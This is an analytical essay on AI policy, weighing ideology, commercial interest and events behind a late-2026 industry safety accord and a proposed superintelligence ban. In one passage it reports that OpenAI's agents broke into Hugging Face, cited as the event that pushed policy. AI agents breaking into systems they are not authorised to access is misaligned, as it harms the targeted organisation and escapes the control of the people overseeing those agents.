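The voluntary accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know the minimum that companies must meet.

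These promises have deadlines, which makes them easier to check than the ones companies made to President Biden in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes an attempt to score companies on those earlier promises. The researchers had to turn phrases such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" into indicators, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had done enough of either. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor sees everything that matters or what will happen if the report is bad.

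The accord only partly fits the administration's earlier ideology. Trump's officials still rely on private companies and avoid binding duties, as they did in 2025. But outside audits were a technocratic demand that they had shown little interest in before. The shift followed the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and polls showed growing alarm.

### Ideology and its rivals

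That sequence suggests that events can push a government towards remedies it would not have chosen on principle, but events do not determine the remedy. Sanders and Casar cited the same break-in when they proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, six days before Trump signed an accord that contains no bans. The three politicians' outlooks explain that difference better than the break-in does.

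Commercial interest also explains some of these facts, such as investors' support for light regulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to opposing political networks. If both donors were only protecting revenue, either at least one misjudged how to do it or they expect to profit from different reputations. Brockman's positions are hard to explain by either ideology or commercial interest. He helped fund the campaign for light regulation, and in November he joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he trusts companies to agree on limits among themselves but distrusts state legislatures, a political belief that is also commercially convenient.

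People may also disagree because they expect different things to happen. Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio said about jobs in separate podcast interviews. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ over whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help, which are questions of cause and effect. They also differ over whether the government should act to help those who lose from a change that benefits people on average, which is a question of values. Party speeches about AI and work probably also mix causal beliefs with values, and counting threats and opportunities cannot separate the two.

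Chueri and Törnberg's collection ends in April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Extending it to 2027 could help to separate the influence of ideology from that of events, by showing how the same parties speak about AI after the incident. If conservatives and radical-right parties begin to describe AI as a threat about as often as the left does, events will have mattered more than ideology. If every party talks about AI more but keeps its earlier view of the problem, that will be strong evidence for the influence of ideology.
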